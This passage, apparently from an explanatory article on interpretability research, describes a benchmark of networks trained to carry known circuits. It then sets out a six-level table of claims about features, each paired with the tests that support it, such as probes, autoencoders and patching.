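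For each task, Evan wrote a simple algorithm and assigned each step to an attention head or an MLP layer. Training then penalised the network if it gave a wrong answer, if its output differed from the algorithm's after the same step was swapped in both, or if its answer changed after a swap of components that the algorithm didn't use. Evan swapped these unused components in random groups rather than one at a time, so that they couldn't act as backups for one another.

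These networks are designed to have layers that serve several tasks, but Evan did not have time to test whether their neurons are polysemantic. A layer could use separate neurons for each task, as the large models that Li and Subramani studied mostly seem to do for unrelated tasks. The benchmark therefore has known answers for layers, but not yet for neurons or directions.

Training also rewarded the networks for passing swap tests, so passing similar tests later is not independent evidence that the circuits are as intended. A different kind of method, such as a sparse autoencoder, would be a more independent check. But Evan points out that if it failed to find the expected features, either the autoencoder or the training could be at fault.

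### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. The table adds the kinds of test that bear on each level.

| Level | What the claim says | Relevant tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations contain some information about the feature. | A probe does better than a guess that ignores the activations. |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder can recover the feature's value to a stated accuracy. | A probe reaches that accuracy on new questions. |
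| 3. Identification | The researcher has found the feature's own direction. | A method recovers the known directions in a benchmark. Similar directions from repeated searches are weaker evidence. |
| 4. Functional substitution | The network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations. | The network still works with a sparse autoencoder's output in place of the original activations. Keeping only the mapped nodes is a similar test for components. |
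| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. | Ablation and patching have the predicted effects, with matched controls and a check for dormant pathways. |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of interventions that the researcher did not use to develop it. | A direction fitted on one task has the predicted effect in another. |

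A claim at one level does not always imply the claims at the levels below it. A learned direction may change behaviour in the intended way even though nobody has shown that it is the feature's own direction. Level 5 includes the pathway as well as the effect because a patch can produce the expected effect by a different route. In GPT-2 Small, the patch shifted the output towards the wrong name through the dormant pathway, not the route that the explanation claimed. Ablation alone doesn't establish level 5, because it doesn't show what the component supplies.

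Level 6 is the most demanding, but many explanations can still pass the same tests. In the XOR network, all 159 matches between algorithms and neurons correctly predicted the result of every swap. A new prediction is most useful when competing explanations imply different results, as they do when the carry and the borrow differ in the invented example.

A claim of double use needs evidence at the required level in each task separately. For a neuron that tracks a digit, the evidence might reach level 5 in addition, because patching the neuron changes the sum as predicted. In subtraction it might reach only level 2, because a probe can read the digit from the neuron but patching it changes nothing. The neuron is active in both tasks, but the evidence shows a function in only one.
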